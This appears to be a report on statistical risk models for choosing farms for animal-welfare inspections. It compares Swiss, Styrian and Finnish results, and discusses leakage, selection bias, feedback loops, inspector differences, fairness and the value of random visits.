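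The index may also rely on information recorded after the inspections whose results it is meant to predict, a problem known as leakage. The researchers summarised each farm's records from January 2014 to October 2019 and don't describe cutting them off at the date of an inspection. Subsidy programmes for better housing, outdoor access and ecological farming were the most influential group of signals, with 24% of the total weight for cattle and 37% for pigs. If a farm left one of these programmes after a bad inspection, its absence could be mistaken for a warning sign that came before the breach. The paper concludes that the index finds most farms with "a history of" problems, which is a more modest claim than predicting new ones.

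Despite the forest's sensitivity, logistic regression and a neural network performed about as well overall. A fourth method, the support vector machine, raised fewer false alarms but missed more at-risk farms. Cutting the cattle signals from 297 to the 100 most important made no significant difference. The researchers preferred the forest partly because they could show which signals had led to a decision, but logistic regression also allows this.

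### The Styrian model

Obenaus and colleagues used gradient boosting, another kind of tree ensemble, in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. They had 3,122 inspection records and 80 signals. Only 8.1% of the records, or about 250, recorded a breach. This gave them roughly three breaches per signal, which is very little data for such a flexible method. They built one model for all species because an inspector who visits a farm checks every species on it.

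On the farms held back for testing, the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.75, so the model ranked a farm with a breach above one without a breach three times out of four. Because the test included so few breaches, the true figure could plausibly be from 0.66 to 0.82.

The AUC treats the whole ranking equally, but an inspectorate cares most about the top. Average precision gives the top more weight. To calculate it, one goes down the list, notes at each farm with a breach what share of the farms so far had one, and averages those shares. If the breaches in a list of ten farms are in first, fourth and tenth place, the shares are 1 in 1, 2 in 4 and 3 in 10, and the average precision is 0.6.

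The Styrian model scored 0.19. A random ranking would score roughly 0.08, about the share of records that are positive, so the model did a little over twice as well as chance. The 95% interval runs from 0.11 to 0.31, or 1.4 to nearly 4 times the random score. The model's ranking is therefore almost certainly better than a random one, but how much better is quite uncertain.

The third measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, compares yes-or-no predictions with the actual results. It runs from −1 for a model that is always wrong to 1 for one that is always right, with 0 for guessing, and a model gains nothing by calling every farm compliant. The Styrian model scored 0.25. The Swiss figures for cattle work out at about 0.24, but the two scores are only loosely comparable because the coefficient depends on how common breaches are.

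These numbers don't show the hit rate Styria would get from its 400 or so visits, because the top 2% of the test set is nine or ten records, far too few to measure one. Obenaus and colleagues did not compare their model with logistic regression. They also did not compare it with the way Styria already chooses farms, because they could not reconstruct the old decisions. The model did better than random selection, but Styria chooses only a fifth of its planned visits at random, so the model may add little to what officials already do.

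### What the model picked up

To see which signals mattered, the researchers used a technique called SHAP. For each farm, it takes the difference between the model's prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the signals. Averaging the size of these shares over all farms gives each signal's overall influence.

| Signal | Average influence | Link with predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
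| All antibiotics for cattle | 0.131 | More antibiotics, lower risk |
| First-line antibiotics for cattle | 0.092 | More antibiotics, lower risk |
| Farmer's age | 0.074 | Mixed |
| Distance from farm to farmer's home | 0.054 | Farther away, higher risk |
| Animal Health Service membership | 0.045 | Members, lower risk |
| Amount of cattle | 0.044 | More cattle, higher risk |
| Amount of poultry | 0.043 | Mixed |
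| Deaths of adult cattle | 0.041 | More deaths, higher risk |

Several of these predictors make sense. For example, a farmer who lives on the farm will notice a sick cow sooner. The Finnish model for sheep also includes whether the owner's address is in a different municipality from the animals. The two models cover different animals in different countries, so their agreement on this predictor is stronger evidence than either model alone.

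The antibiotic results are harder to interpret. High use in cattle, unlike in pigs, may lower the predicted risk because it shows that somebody is noticing and treating sick animals. But having no data on cattle antibiotics also lowered the risk, and larger amounts of one restricted group of antibiotics raised it. In Austria, veterinarians may hand over certain antibiotics only to members of the Animal Health Service who have taken a course, so a record of antibiotics is partly a record of membership, and SHAP divides the contribution to the prediction between the two. These results don't show that giving cows more antibiotics would prevent breaches.

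In Finland, farms with fewer cattle are riskier, while in Styria the predicted risk tends to rise with the number of cattle. Small Finnish farms may have older barns, or inspectors may find more faults where there are more animals to look at. Whatever the reason, a herd-size weight from one country may be wrong in another.

Missing data can be informative too. In 2.6% of the Styrian records the farmer's home address was unavailable, and the model gave those farms a higher risk. Some of these farmers may never have filled in the form, which fits the idea that disorganised farmers neglect other things as well. Other farms had no address because they no longer kept animals, in some cases because the authority had banned the keeper. Where there was a ban, the address was missing because of the breach it seems to predict.

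Obenaus and colleagues acknowledge this possible leakage for the missing addresses, but it may extend beyond them. The registers don't keep past values of details such as age and address, so the researchers used the values at the time of modelling for every year from 2019. If a farmer retired after an inspection found a breach in 2019 and a daughter took over, the model would link the breach to her age and address. These details account for three of the ten most influential signals, so the model may perform worse when Styria uses it to choose future visits than it did in testing.

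The Swiss researchers filled gaps in the records with zeros. Many farms had no workforce entry, so the random forest received the same value for them as for farms with no workers. Workforce was still one of the strongest single predictors, and part of its strength may come from the missing entries.

Another signal was the share of cattle with proper names instead of technical labels. The Swiss researchers conclude that naming animals and reporting movements on time improve welfare, even though they also warn that correlation is not causation. It is much more likely that farmers who name their cows also tend to look after them. Requiring a name for every cow would make the signal useless and would not improve the cows' welfare.

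### Explaining a choice to a farmer

A farmer chosen for inspection by risk is entitled to wonder why, and may have to give up half a day for the visit, even though an inspection is not a punishment. If the inspectorate had picked farms at random, it would owe no explanation beyond that. Explaining a risk-based choice also lets the farmer correct a wrong record, and can help the inspector decide what to look at.

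With points or logistic regression, the inspectorate can explain briefly and completely why it chose a farm. Lake farm's owner would hear that nobody has inspected the farm before, that 6% of its adult cattle died last year and that it gets no welfare payment. SHAP can produce a similar list for a tree model, but the reasons may be less helpful. A Styrian farmer might learn that the main reasons were his age, the distance to his house and the small amount of antibiotics his cows had received. He could reasonably feel insulted that his age counted, he can hardly change the distance, and he might conclude that he should give his cows more antibiotics, which would be dangerous.

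There is a case for accepting choices that are harder to explain if the trees find many more suffering animals, since an easy explanation does nothing for a cow with an untreated infection. But that would require a large gain in accuracy, and the Swiss comparison found almost none. Trees may gain an advantage as registers grow, particularly for signals like age. The Styrian model gave both young and old farmers a higher risk and those in between a more neutral one, a pattern that a basic logistic regression would miss unless an analyst added it.

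Better data may improve an inspectorate's predictions more than a more complicated method would. Neither the Swiss nor the Styrian model uses the results of a farm's earlier inspections, although EU law requires authorities to consider an operator's past record and the Finnish model relies on it. Obenaus and colleagues intend their model to support, not replace, officials who can take that record into account. Farmers can also understand past breaches more easily than any other reason for a visit.

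For now, logistic regression that includes past inspections looks like the sensible default. An inspectorate could run a tree model alongside it for a year and switch only if the tree model did clearly better on inspections made after both models were finished.

Leaving out past inspections also disadvantages compliant farmers. The Swiss random forest kept flagging some compliant farms across repeated runs, mostly ones that didn't take part in the welfare programmes, and the problem was worst for dairy farms outside the ecological schemes. If Switzerland used the model as it stands, a farmer who doesn't take part in these programmes could pass every inspection and still be near the top of the list the next year.

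## Does targeting find more violations than random selection?

In Finland, targeted visits have recently found breaches about twice as often as random ones. Most of the direct evidence comes from Finland because the Finnish Food Authority publishes how often each kind of visit finds breaches, which few inspectorates seem to do. The gain from targeting is clear for cattle farms, likely for sheep farms and unproven for pig and poultry farms.

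### What makes a comparison fair?

Random and targeted visits should take place in the same year, because a new law or a bad harvest can change how many farms break the rules. The same inspectors should make both kinds of visit with the same checklist, since some inspectors are stricter than others.

Ideally, inspectors also wouldn't know why a farm was on their list, because an inspector who expects trouble may look harder for it. Suppose 50% of targeted farms and 30% of randomly selected farms have a breach, but inspectors notice 90% of the breaches on targeted farms and only 75% on the others. They would record breaches on 45% of targeted visits and 22.5% of random ones, giving a measured lift of 2 when the true lift is about 1.7.

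Finland meets most of these conditions. Each year the authority draws up one national sample, partly random and partly targeted, and inspectors visit both groups under the same national instructions. It is unclear from the authority's annual reports whether inspectors know how each farm was selected. Inspectors who aren't told could often guess, because an earlier breach is one of the main signals for targeting and they may have recorded it themselves. The measured lifts could therefore be somewhat too high.

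Differences between regions could also distort the results. Mikkonen and colleagues report that in 2025 the share of non-compliant farms was highest in eastern Finland, on the Åland islands and in the southwest, and lowest in Lapland. Inspectors also completed every planned visit in Lapland but only 62% of those in western and inland Finland. If the model picks many farms in regions with strict inspectors, their strictness will look like good targeting. Comparing targeted and random visits within each region would show whether this happens, but the annual reports don't break the results down that way.

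### Five years of Finnish visits

The authority selects farms for targeted inspection in two ways. One selection uses signals chosen to predict welfare breaches. The other is for conditionality checks on farm subsidies and also uses signals from other areas of farm regulation. The table shows the share of farms with a breach in each group, starting with Ruokavirasto's results for 2020.

| Year | Welfare selection | Subsidy selection | All targeted farms | Random farms | Lift (all targeted) |
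|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | not given | not given | 30% | 7% | 4.3 |
| 2022 | 35% | 30% | 33% | 20% | 1.7 |
| 2023 | 39% | 21% | 29% | 24% | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 55% | 45% | 51% | 20% | 2.6 |
| 2025 | 43% | 48% | 45% | 22% | 2.0 |

For 2021, Ruokavirasto gives only a combined rate of 25% for targeted and random farms.

Targeted visits found violations at a higher rate than random visits in all five years, but the lift ranged from 1.2 to 4.3. Much of this variation comes from the small random samples. The 2020 percentages imply about three breaches on some 43 random farms, so the true base rate could plausibly have been anywhere between 1% and 19%. At 19%, the lift would have been only 1.6, so the 4.3 doesn't show that Finland was much better at targeting in 2020 than it is now.

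The 2025 result is more reliable. The published percentages imply 170 to 195 targeted farms and 95 to 120 randomly selected ones, depending on whether the analysis included poultry. With samples of that size, the 95% interval for the lift runs from about 1.4 to 3. Chance is very unlikely to explain the whole gap, but a true lift of 1.5 or 2.5 would fit the data about as well as 2.

The figure for 2023 is low because it combines two groups of farms, which hides most of the gain from the welfare selection. Farms in that selection had significantly more breaches than random ones, with a lift of 1.6. Ruokavirasto chose the other 122 farms using the subsidy selection, and breaches were slightly less common on those farms than on random ones.

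### Cattle

Cattle farms provide most of the data and the clearest results. In 2025, inspectors found a breach on 51% of targeted cattle farms and 19% of random ones, a lift of 2.7. In 2024 the figures were 56% and 16%, a lift of 3.5.

The percentages and yearly totals give approximate numbers of farms. In 2025, inspectors found about 64 non-compliant farms on 125 targeted visits and 13 on 70 random visits. At the random rate, inspectors would have found about 24 on 125 visits, so targeting led them to about 40 more.

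Over the five years in the table, the same method gives roughly 280 breaches on 690 targeted cattle farms (41%) and 40 on 240 random ones (17%), a lift of about 2.5 (95% interval 1.8 to 3.3). This is probably the best single estimate of what targeting achieves in Finland, although it averages over models that changed from year to year.

Even with targeting, inspectors find only a small share of non-compliant farms. The authority planned 240 cattle inspections for 2025, which it describes as 4% of farms with at least ten cattle, so there must be about 6,000 such farms. If 19% of them were non-compliant, inspectors found 77 of 1,140 non-compliant farms, or about 7%. The same number of visits to randomly chosen farms would have found about 3%.

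Most of these breaches affected the animals directly. Missing or incomplete records made up 7% of the faults on cattle farms in 2025. On 21 of the 195 farms, older cattle had no clean, dry place to lie down, and on 15 they didn't get enough clean, suitable feed.

### Sheep, pigs and chickens

| Animals, 2025 | Farms inspected | Breaches on targeted farms | Breaches on random farms | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
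| Cattle | 195 | 51% | 19% | 2.7 |
| Sheep | 37 | 45% | 22% | 2.0 |
| Pigs | 34 | not given | not given | none found |
| Meat chickens | 23 | 40% | 38% | about 1 |

The sheep percentages are almost the same as the national ones, but they are much weaker evidence because they come from so few farms. Mikkonen and colleagues describe the difference as not quite statistically significant, but it is further from significance than that suggests. Even if the 37 farms had been split evenly between the two groups, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven.

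A standard formula gives the number of farms, n, that an inspectorate would need in each group to detect such a gap:

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² ÷ (p − q)²

Here p and q are the two true rates, 0.45 and 0.22, and m is their average, 0.335. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. The result is (1.31 + 0.54)² ÷ 0.053, or about 65 farms in each group and 130 in total.

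Finland inspected barely a quarter as many sheep farms or pig farms in 2025. With 18 farms in each group, the statistical power falls to about 30%, so a selection method that doubled the hit rate would fail the significance test in most years. A non-significant result from samples this small is very weak evidence about whether the method works.

For sheep, the targeted and random violation rates were 30% and 17% in 2022, 60% and 29% in 2023, and 60% and 26% in 2024. The 2022 random rate is based on six farms, and only the 2024 gap came close to statistical significance. But the targeted rate was about twice the random rate in all four years from 2022 to 2025, which would be unlikely if targeting had no effect. However, the 60% rates in 2023 and 2024 cover only farms in the welfare selection. When the subsidy selection is included, the gap disappears in 2023 and narrows to 53% against 26%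 in 2024.

The pig results follow no such pattern. Breaches were more common on targeted farms than on randomly selected ones in 2022 (42% against 25%), but less common in 2023 (19% against 25%). In 2024, Ruokavirasto found breaches on 67% of the pig farms in the welfare selection and 20% of random ones, a significant difference. However, the published figures imply that the 67% is based on no more than a dozen farms. In 2025, targeting again failed to outperform random selection, but inspectors found only eight non-compliant pig farms, so a few farms could have changed the result.

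Finland chose 13 of the 23 chicken farms at random and the other ten through the subsidy selection, so the figures don't test a welfare model. Inspectors found violations on four of the ten targeted farms (40%) and five of the 13 random ones (38%). The year before, the rates were 40% and 18%, again with only ten targeted farms. Neither year's result is a reason to adopt or abandon targeting for chickens.

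A risk model can fail when inspectors use it on different animals, as happened on fur farms in 2022. The authority concentrated on farms with mink and raccoon dogs that year because it had visited mainly fox and raccoon dog farms the year before. Its risk analysis used data mostly about foxes, and the targeting didn't work. Ruokavirasto suggests that the risk factors for mink may be different.

### A new model and a new law

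In Finland, the hit rate of targeted visits rose from 29% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. By then, the country had switched both selections from risk points to logistic regression, the new animal welfare law had taken effect, and the authority had rewritten parts of the checklist to match the law.

The hit rate of random visits fell slightly, so the law can't simply have made breaches more common everywhere. A random sample from the same year helps because anything that affects all farms equally raises the hit rates of both random and targeted visits and leaves the lift much the same.

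But the law may not have affected all farms equally. It requires a continuous water supply wherever animals live permanently, and Mikkonen and colleagues think this probably explains the large number of water faults in 2025. They also note that some farmers may have struggled to pay for the changes. The model tends to pick farms with old barns and little money, so the law could have created new breaches mainly on targeted farms. In that case, the lift would have risen even with the old method.

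The evidence that the statistical model finds more violations than the points system is also weaker than the overall figures suggest. In the welfare selection, inspectors found breaches on 49% of visits to cattle farms chosen by points in 2020 and 48% in 2022. In 2023, the model's first year, they found breaches on 40% of visits, while the rate for randomly chosen farms rose from 17% to 25%. With only about 60 such farms a year, the drop could easily be chance, but the figures show no immediate improvement. The subsidy selection, which switched to the model a year later, improved much more.

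The subsidy selection also shrank from 122 farms in 2023 to 82 in 2024, so a larger share of the targeted visits went to farms the authority had picked for welfare reasons. This would have raised the overall hit rate by a few percentage points even if neither selection had improved.

### Why did the subsidy selection do so well?

In 2025, inspectors found breaches on 48% of the farms in the subsidy selection and 43% of those in the welfare selection. Mikkonen and colleagues don't give a reason for the difference, but with 73 farms in the subsidy selection and roughly 100 in the welfare selection, chance could easily produce a five-point gap. The two selections probably worked about equally well, which still seems odd because the subsidy selection was designed partly for other farm rules.

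Targeting may work partly because farmers who break one kind of rule tend to break others. Inspectors visiting Finnish cattle farms in 2020 found welfare breaches on 53% of farms with earlier faults at subsidy checks, compared with 15% of farms without any. Faults at subsidy checks seem to predict welfare breaches better in Finland than in Britain, where the two were not associated.

The mix of species in each selection may also affect the results. The welfare model failed for pigs in 2025, and those visits lowered the welfare selection's average. Comparing each species separately would be fairer. Ruokavirasto did this for cattle in 2022, when the violation rate was 48% for the welfare selection, 27% for the subsidy selection and 17% for random farms.

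An inspectorate with a good general model of rule-breaking may therefore not need a separate one for welfare. But one good year isn't enough to rely on, since the subsidy selection did no better than random selection in 2023.

### Which signals held up?

The Finnish reports also show how well particular signals predicted breaches on visits made after the authority had chosen those signals. This is a harder test than finding a pattern in old records. The figures below are the shares of cattle farms with a breach.

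| Signal | Year | Farms with the signal | Other farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier welfare breach | 2020 | 67% | 40% |
| Earlier welfare breach | 2022 | 70% | 33% |
| Faults at the latest animal registration check | 2020 | 75% | 40% |
| Faults at the latest animal registration check | 2022 | 64% | 38% |
| Applied for a welfare payment but didn't get it | 2022 | 48% | 18% |
| 5 to 7 risk points in total | 2020 | 55% | 28% |

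Earlier welfare breaches predicted new ones in both years, as did faults in marking and registering animals. Breaches were also more common on farms with more points, as one would expect if the points measured real risk.

Breach rates in the comparison groups are well above those of randomly selected farms, so many of the farms in these groups were probably on the list because of some other signal. The table therefore probably understates the difference in breach rates between farms with an earlier breach and ordinary farms.

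Other signals did worse. Late reporting to the cattle register made no difference in 2020 and no significant difference in 2022, which fits the weak results for late paperwork elsewhere. The refused welfare payment was very informative in 2022 but had made no difference in 2020. In 2020 breaches were more common on farms where nobody had slaughtered cattle for home use (66%) than on farms where somebody had (36%), the opposite of what the authority expected. An inspectorate that doesn't check its signals against new visits could keep sending inspectors to the wrong farms for years.

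### Emergencies and complaints

Inspectors rarely find animals in immediate danger on either targeted or random visits. In the five years for which Finland reports the two types separately, inspectors made 1,564 sample inspections of farms with animals. They had to take urgent measures, such as arranging food or care on the spot, on only six farms, or 0.4%. The reports don't show how many of the six were on the targeted list, but with so few cases, a comparison would reveal little.

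Inspections prompted by complaints find emergencies much more often than sample inspections do. In 2022, officials took urgent measures in 5% of suspicion-based inspections of farm animals, more than ten times the rate at sample inspections. The suspicion-based inspections include horses and backyard hens, so the two types of inspection cover somewhat different kinds of keeper.

In Britain, inspectors found suffering about 70 times as often on complaint visits as on random visits to subsidy claimants, and no risk model described so far comes close to that. Finland's targeted inspections were about twice as likely as random ones to find ordinary breaches, such as dirty bedding, unsafe pens and poor access to water.

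A hit rate can also be high because someone had already noticed a problem before the welfare inspection began. When Finnish officials saw signs of a welfare problem during another check in 2025 and widened the visit to cover welfare, they recorded a breach 78% of the time. The rate for targeted farms was 45%, but an inspectorate can't plan the widened visits.

### Lorries

Finland also targets transport inspections, and the gain appears very large. The authority asks regional veterinarians to concentrate on horses and on animals that dealers are moving. From 2022 to 2025, inspectors found faults in 69 of 164 horse transports (42%) and 72 of 1,446 other transports (5%), so the rate for horses was more than eight times as high.

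This isn't a fair test of targeting, however, because there is no random sample. Most checks take place at slaughterhouses, where veterinarians inspect lorries as they unload, while regional and municipal veterinarians stop vehicles on the road. The ratio therefore compares different inspectors and different kinds of haulier. In addition, 80% of the faults found at transport inspections in 2025 were in paperwork, such as journey documents, drivers' certificates or permits. Of the 16 faulty horse transports, three had loose goods in the animals' compartment that could have injured a horse, and nearly all the other problems were missing documents.

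By contrast, an Italian study of pig transport, published in 2026, found that pigs in inspected consignments were less likely to die than pigs in the rest. Inspectors checked fewer than 2% of consignments. If they had been choosing the journeys most dangerous for the animals, one would expect higher mortality in the consignments they checked.

The Italian result has several possible explanations. Inspectors may have worked at times and places where conditions were better, or chosen consignments for reasons unrelated to the risk of death. Hauliers who expected a check may have left weak pigs behind. The study compares inspected consignments with uninspected ones, rather than targeted with random ones, so it can't be used to calculate lift. Deaths are also a different outcome from breaches, since a lorry with no valid permit can deliver every pig alive. Even so, the result suggests that inspections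 don't automatically reach the animals at greatest risk.

### How much do other countries add?

Comparisons as direct as Finland's are hard to find. The Czech and Styrian hit rates mix farms that officials chose for different reasons, so we can't calculate a lift from them. In a regional project in northern Finland from 2020 to 2022, officials visited about 90 cattle farms that were either unknown to inspectors or had a history of problems, and found breaches on 35%. The national breach rate in random cattle inspections was 3% in 2020 and 17% in 2022, so the project probably found breaches at a higher rate than random selection would have. But the project included no random visits, and northern farms may differ from the national average.

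The Finnish figures are stronger evidence than the Swiss and Austrian ones because they come from visits that inspectors made after the selection. The Swiss and Austrian models appear to perform at least as well as Finland's, but their scores come from past inspections.

The Swiss model also had a higher maximum possible lift. Its target was the worst 3.9% of cattle farms, so its lift could in principle exceed 25, while Finland's base rate of 22% in 2025 limits the lift to 4.5. The Swiss lift of about 3 for cattle therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a better model than a Finnish lift of 2 does.

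## How can targeting mislead, and how many visits should stay random?

An inspectorate only gets results from the farms it visits. If it uses those results to choose the next farms, it can keep returning to the same kinds of farm for years without discovering that others are just as bad. Random visits are the main protection against this. For an inspectorate that makes 200 visits a year, about 50 random ones seem worth making, even though it would miss some breaches that targeted visits would have found.

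### Learning from a lopsided sample

In a hypothetical region with 1,000 small farms and 1,000 large ones, 20% of each are non-compliant. Officials choose 50 small farms at random and find 10 breaches. They visit large farms only after a complaint, so they find 20 breaches in 50 visits.

An analyst who fits a model to these 100 results will conclude that large farms are twice as likely to break the rules. That is true of the farms in the records but false for the region, because the records contain no large farms that nobody complained about. This selection bias would remain with 1,000 visits chosen in the same way, and the analyst would be more confident in the same wrong answer.

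The usual test on held-back farms wouldn't reveal the problem either. In the Styrian study, the test farms had been selected in the same way as the farms used to fit the model. Obenaus and colleagues note that complaints from the public can make up for some, but not all, of what inspectors miss.

In the invented region, the analyst could fix the error if officials had noted why they chose each farm. Comparing only the visits that followed a complaint, or only those chosen at random, would stop the model from treating size as a sign of risk. But many inspection records omit the reason or list several.

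### How a head start grows

Selection bias gets worse when each year's results decide the next year's visits. Suppose Farm A and Farm B have the same broken drinkers and wet bedding, and an inspector would find a breach at either farm in any year. The inspectorate gives a farm 3 points for every recorded breach and visits the farms with the most points. In the first year, an inspector happens to be at Farm A to check the milk.

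| Year | Farm A | Farm A's points | Farm B | Farm B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Visit during a milk check, breach | 3 | No visit | 0 |
| 2 | Visit because of its points, breach | 6 | No visit | 0 |
| 3 | Visit because of its points, breach | 9 | No visit | 0 |

After three years, Farm A looks like a repeat offender and Farm B has no recorded breaches, although the cows on both farms lie in equally wet bedding. The inspectorate also appears to be choosing its visits well, because every visit to Farm A found a breach. Scoring farms by the share of visits that find a breach, rather than by the number of breaches, could stop Farm A's score from climbing, but the inspectorate would still know nothing about Farm B.

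Ensign, Friedler and colleagues proved in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) that this kind of loop can occur even if officers record everything correctly. In their model, a police officer chooses between two areas each day by drawing a ball from an urn, with red balls for one area and black balls for the other. He puts the ball back and goes to the matching area. If he finds a crime there, he adds another ball of the same colour, which makes him more likely to return.

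If both areas have the same crime rate, the officer never finds this out. His visits settle into a split that depends on luck and on the starting number of balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely, including one close to 95 to 5. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the second area eventually gets all the visits, although a split in proportion to crime would give it about 52%.

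Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, that started with 609 and 379 recorded incidents. Based on estimates of drug use, the first area should have received 56.7% of the visits, but it ended up with all of them. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

For farms, complaints and death records serve the same purpose as residents' reports, because they also come from places no inspector has visited. Farmers also fix faults, and in most systems a clean visit lowers a farm's score. A total runaway feedback loop is therefore unlikely. The more realistic danger is that a district or type of farm with an early bad reputation keeps getting more visits than it should.

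### Strict and lenient inspectors

Differences between inspectors can also distort a model. The clearest example is from Chicago, where the health department began using logistic regression in 2015 to decide which restaurants to inspect first. The model predicts critical violations, such as food kept at unsafe temperatures.

Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic (2019) found in *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* that the model's strongest predictor was which group of inspectors had made the previous visit. One group had found critical violations on 40.6% of its visits and another on 2.4%. Based on the model's weights, which *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (2021) also lists, a restaurant's predicted odds of a violation were about 17 times as high if the first group had made the previous visit as if the second had. Having both a serious and a critical violation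 at that visit only doubled the predicted odds.

In a test on 1,637 inspections, the model put all 99 restaurants last visited by the first group of inspectors among the first 234 to inspect. Inspectors found critical violations at 43 of the 99, so knowing which group had last visited did help predict violations. But if the same strict inspectors tended to return to the same restaurants, it would have predicted well even if the kitchens were no worse than average. Restaurants can't choose their inspector, and Kannan and colleagues argue that this information shouldn't affect their scores at all.

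Animal welfare inspectors report a similar problem. Lundmark Hedman, Ewerlöf and colleagues surveyed Sweden's official inspectors for *Official and private animal welfare inspectors' perception of their own on-site inspections* (2025) and received 108 replies, a response rate of 43%. Of those who replied, 98% thought uniform assessments were important, but only 47% thought that they and their colleagues usually made them. Almost two thirds found some legal requirements hard to interpret, and several wondered what words like "enough" and "temporarily" meant in practice. About half said they usually let small breaches of measurement rules pass if the animals were otherwise well kept.

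Inspectors don't always follow clear guidance. Those in *Cattle Cleanliness from the View of Swedish Farmers* often let a few dirty cattle pass, although Swedish guidelines require them to act even if only one animal is dirty. Training has limits too. In their earlier study of dairy farms, Lundmark Hedman and colleagues found that the results of private checks by the dairy company Arla depended on which inspector came, despite Arla's efforts to make its inspectors more consistent.

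An inspectorate can measure the problem by sending two inspectors to the same farms separately. It can also include the inspector's identity when fitting the model, then score every farm as if an inspector of average strictness had made the last visit. This adjustment only works if strict and lenient inspectors have visited similar farms, so it helps to assign inspectors to some visits at random.

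### Out-of-date registers

The problem of empty farms went beyond Finnish turkey farms, which were the worst case. In Mikkonen and colleagues' figures, 35 of the 350 completed sample inspections in 2025, or 10%, were of farms with no animals at the time. At that rate, an inspectorate making 200 visits would lose 20 to empty farms.

Better registers wouldn't prevent every wasted trip. Finnish municipal officials made another 3,229 attempted visits that year, probably mostly about welfare, without reaching the people or places they had come to check. The authority regards these failed visits as a considerable waste but still thinks inspectors should arrive unannounced.

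The opposite error is harder to notice, because neither a risk model nor a lottery can select a farm whose animals are unregistered. The base rate from random visits therefore describes only registered farms, and the inspectorate has to rely on complaints or luck to find the rest.

A register can also list the wrong person. Obenaus and colleagues point out that some Styrian farmers have officially retired but still run their farms day to day. The model would then use the age of the new registered owner, who may have little to do with the animals.

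### Keepers who learn which records count

A risk signal is most reliable when nobody has a reason to change it. Hiding deaths takes some effort, but a farmer can easily improve the paperwork, for example by registering a home address at the farm or sending in a subsidy application, without treating the cows any better.

Many farmers already use sensors to monitor their animals' health, and an inspectorate could use the data to find farms in trouble. But Obenaus and colleagues warn that fewer farmers might adopt these systems if authorities used the data for surveillance. Targeting inspections this way could therefore make it harder for some farmers to notice sick animals.

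Keeping the model's weights secret would make the model harder to manipulate, but farmers would also find it harder to spot mistakes in their records. A sensible compromise is to publish the list of signals but not the exact weights or cut-offs.

Random visits do little to deter any one farmer. With 50 random visits a year among 10,000 farms, each farm has a 0.5% chance of getting one. Random visits are more useful for detecting when a risk signal has stopped working, because inspectors will then start to find breaches on randomly chosen farms whose records look perfect.

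### Is it fair to use a farmer's age or address?

Age was the third most influential signal in the Styrian model, so a careful 75-year-old farmer could get a visit because other farmers of that age have had breaches. Ayaydın (2023) treats this as the most basic layer of bias in *Towards an Assessment Framework for Inspection Strategies*, a master's thesis prompted by a question from the Dutch food inspectorate. An inspectorate should ask whether it is fair to judge one business by data about others before it asks whether the data or the model is biased.

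Taken strictly, that objection would rule out almost every signal except a farm's own record, since herd size and barn type also rely on comparisons with other farms. But a farmer's age is harder to defend as a signal than an old barn, because the farmer can't change it and it doesn't directly affect the animals. The pattern may also partly reflect selection bias, if officials used to visit older farmers more readily when they suspected trouble.

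Some older farmers do struggle to cope, however. Mikkonen and colleagues describe small, run-down farms whose owners are fairly old and no longer want to invest, and regard the owners' age as a risk factor for breaches. An early visit may also lead to help before the animals suffer badly.

An inspectorate can at least measure what it would lose by leaving age out, by fitting the model both ways and comparing how many breaches each version finds on later visits. If the difference is small, it should drop age. If it is large, fairness to farmers conflicts with the interests of their animals, and somebody accountable should decide openly what to do.

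The distance between a farmer's home and farm is easier to justify, because it affects how soon the farmer notices a sick animal. But Obenaus and colleagues suggest that some farmers who live elsewhere may see problems that people living on the farm have stopped noticing.

The law limits how an inspectorate can use personal data. A farmer's physical and mental health often affects the animals, but Obenaus and colleagues say that data protection rules and poor access make it almost impossible to include in a study. Combining data from several Austrian states might also require changes to the law. EU data protection law restricts significant decisions about people that are made entirely by computer. It is debatable whether choosing a farm for inspection is significant enough to count, but the Styrian researchers avoid the question by leaving the choice to officials.

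Finland's animal welfare law overrides confidentiality rules in specific cases. Officials who learn that a keeper under supervision has moved to another area must tell the authority there, and certain professionals must report welfare problems they see. This seems better than giving an inspectorate everybody's health records, because a report concerns particular animals and most farmers' private lives stay private.

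### When more violations are good news

Suppose the share of non-compliant farms falls from 20% to 16%, while better signals raise the lift of targeted visits from 1.5 to 2.5. The hit rate of those visits then rises from 30% to 40%. Anyone who saw only the hit rate would think compliance was getting worse, even though fewer farms were breaking the rules.

A rising hit rate doesn't prove that targeting has improved. After Chicago introduced a model to target restaurant inspections, Kannan and colleagues expected routine inspections to find at least as many violations as before, and inspections after complaints to find no more. But the hit rates of both rose. Inspectors may have become stricter, or the mix of restaurants may have changed, so it's unclear from the figures whether the model helped.

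One of Finland's official goals has this ambiguity. More than 85% of the farms in its sample inspections are supposed to be compliant, but in 2025 only 64% were. Mikkonen and colleagues acknowledge that the goal partly conflicts with targeting, because inspectors find more breaches when they choose riskier farms. They expect to keep missing the goal if they target well.

The authority could have raised the figure to about 78% by making only random visits, without improving conditions for any animal. If it keeps the same mix of visits and a lift of 2, it would reach the goal only if the share of non-compliant farms in the country fell from 22% to below 10%.

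The obvious solution is to apply the goal to random visits only. Finland would still have missed it in 2025, but the figure would have described Finnish farms as a whole. But with only about 100 farms visited at random, the true share of compliant farms could plausibly have been anywhere from 70% to 86%.

### The price of random visits

How many random visits are enough depends on what they cost and how much an inspectorate learns from them. In the invented region from the start of this report, an inspectorate makes 200 visits a year, with a hit rate of 20% for random visits and 40% for targeted ones. Each visit it moves from the targeted list to the lottery loses 0.2 findings on average:

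findings lost = random visits × (0.40 − 0.20)

The margin of error for the base rate, at the usual 95% level, is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ random visits)

With 50 random visits, the inspectorate loses 10 findings and can estimate the base rate to within about 11 percentage points. The last column of the table gives the rough chance that one year's results will show a statistically significant difference between targeted and random visits.

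| Random visits | Breaches found | Findings lost | Margin for the base rate | Chance of confirming that targeting works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 | no estimate | none |
| 20 | 76 | 4 | ±18 points | 40% |
| 50 | 70 | 10 | ±11 points | 75% |
| 100 | 60 | 20 | ±8 points | 88% |
| 200 | 40 | 40 | ±6 points | none |

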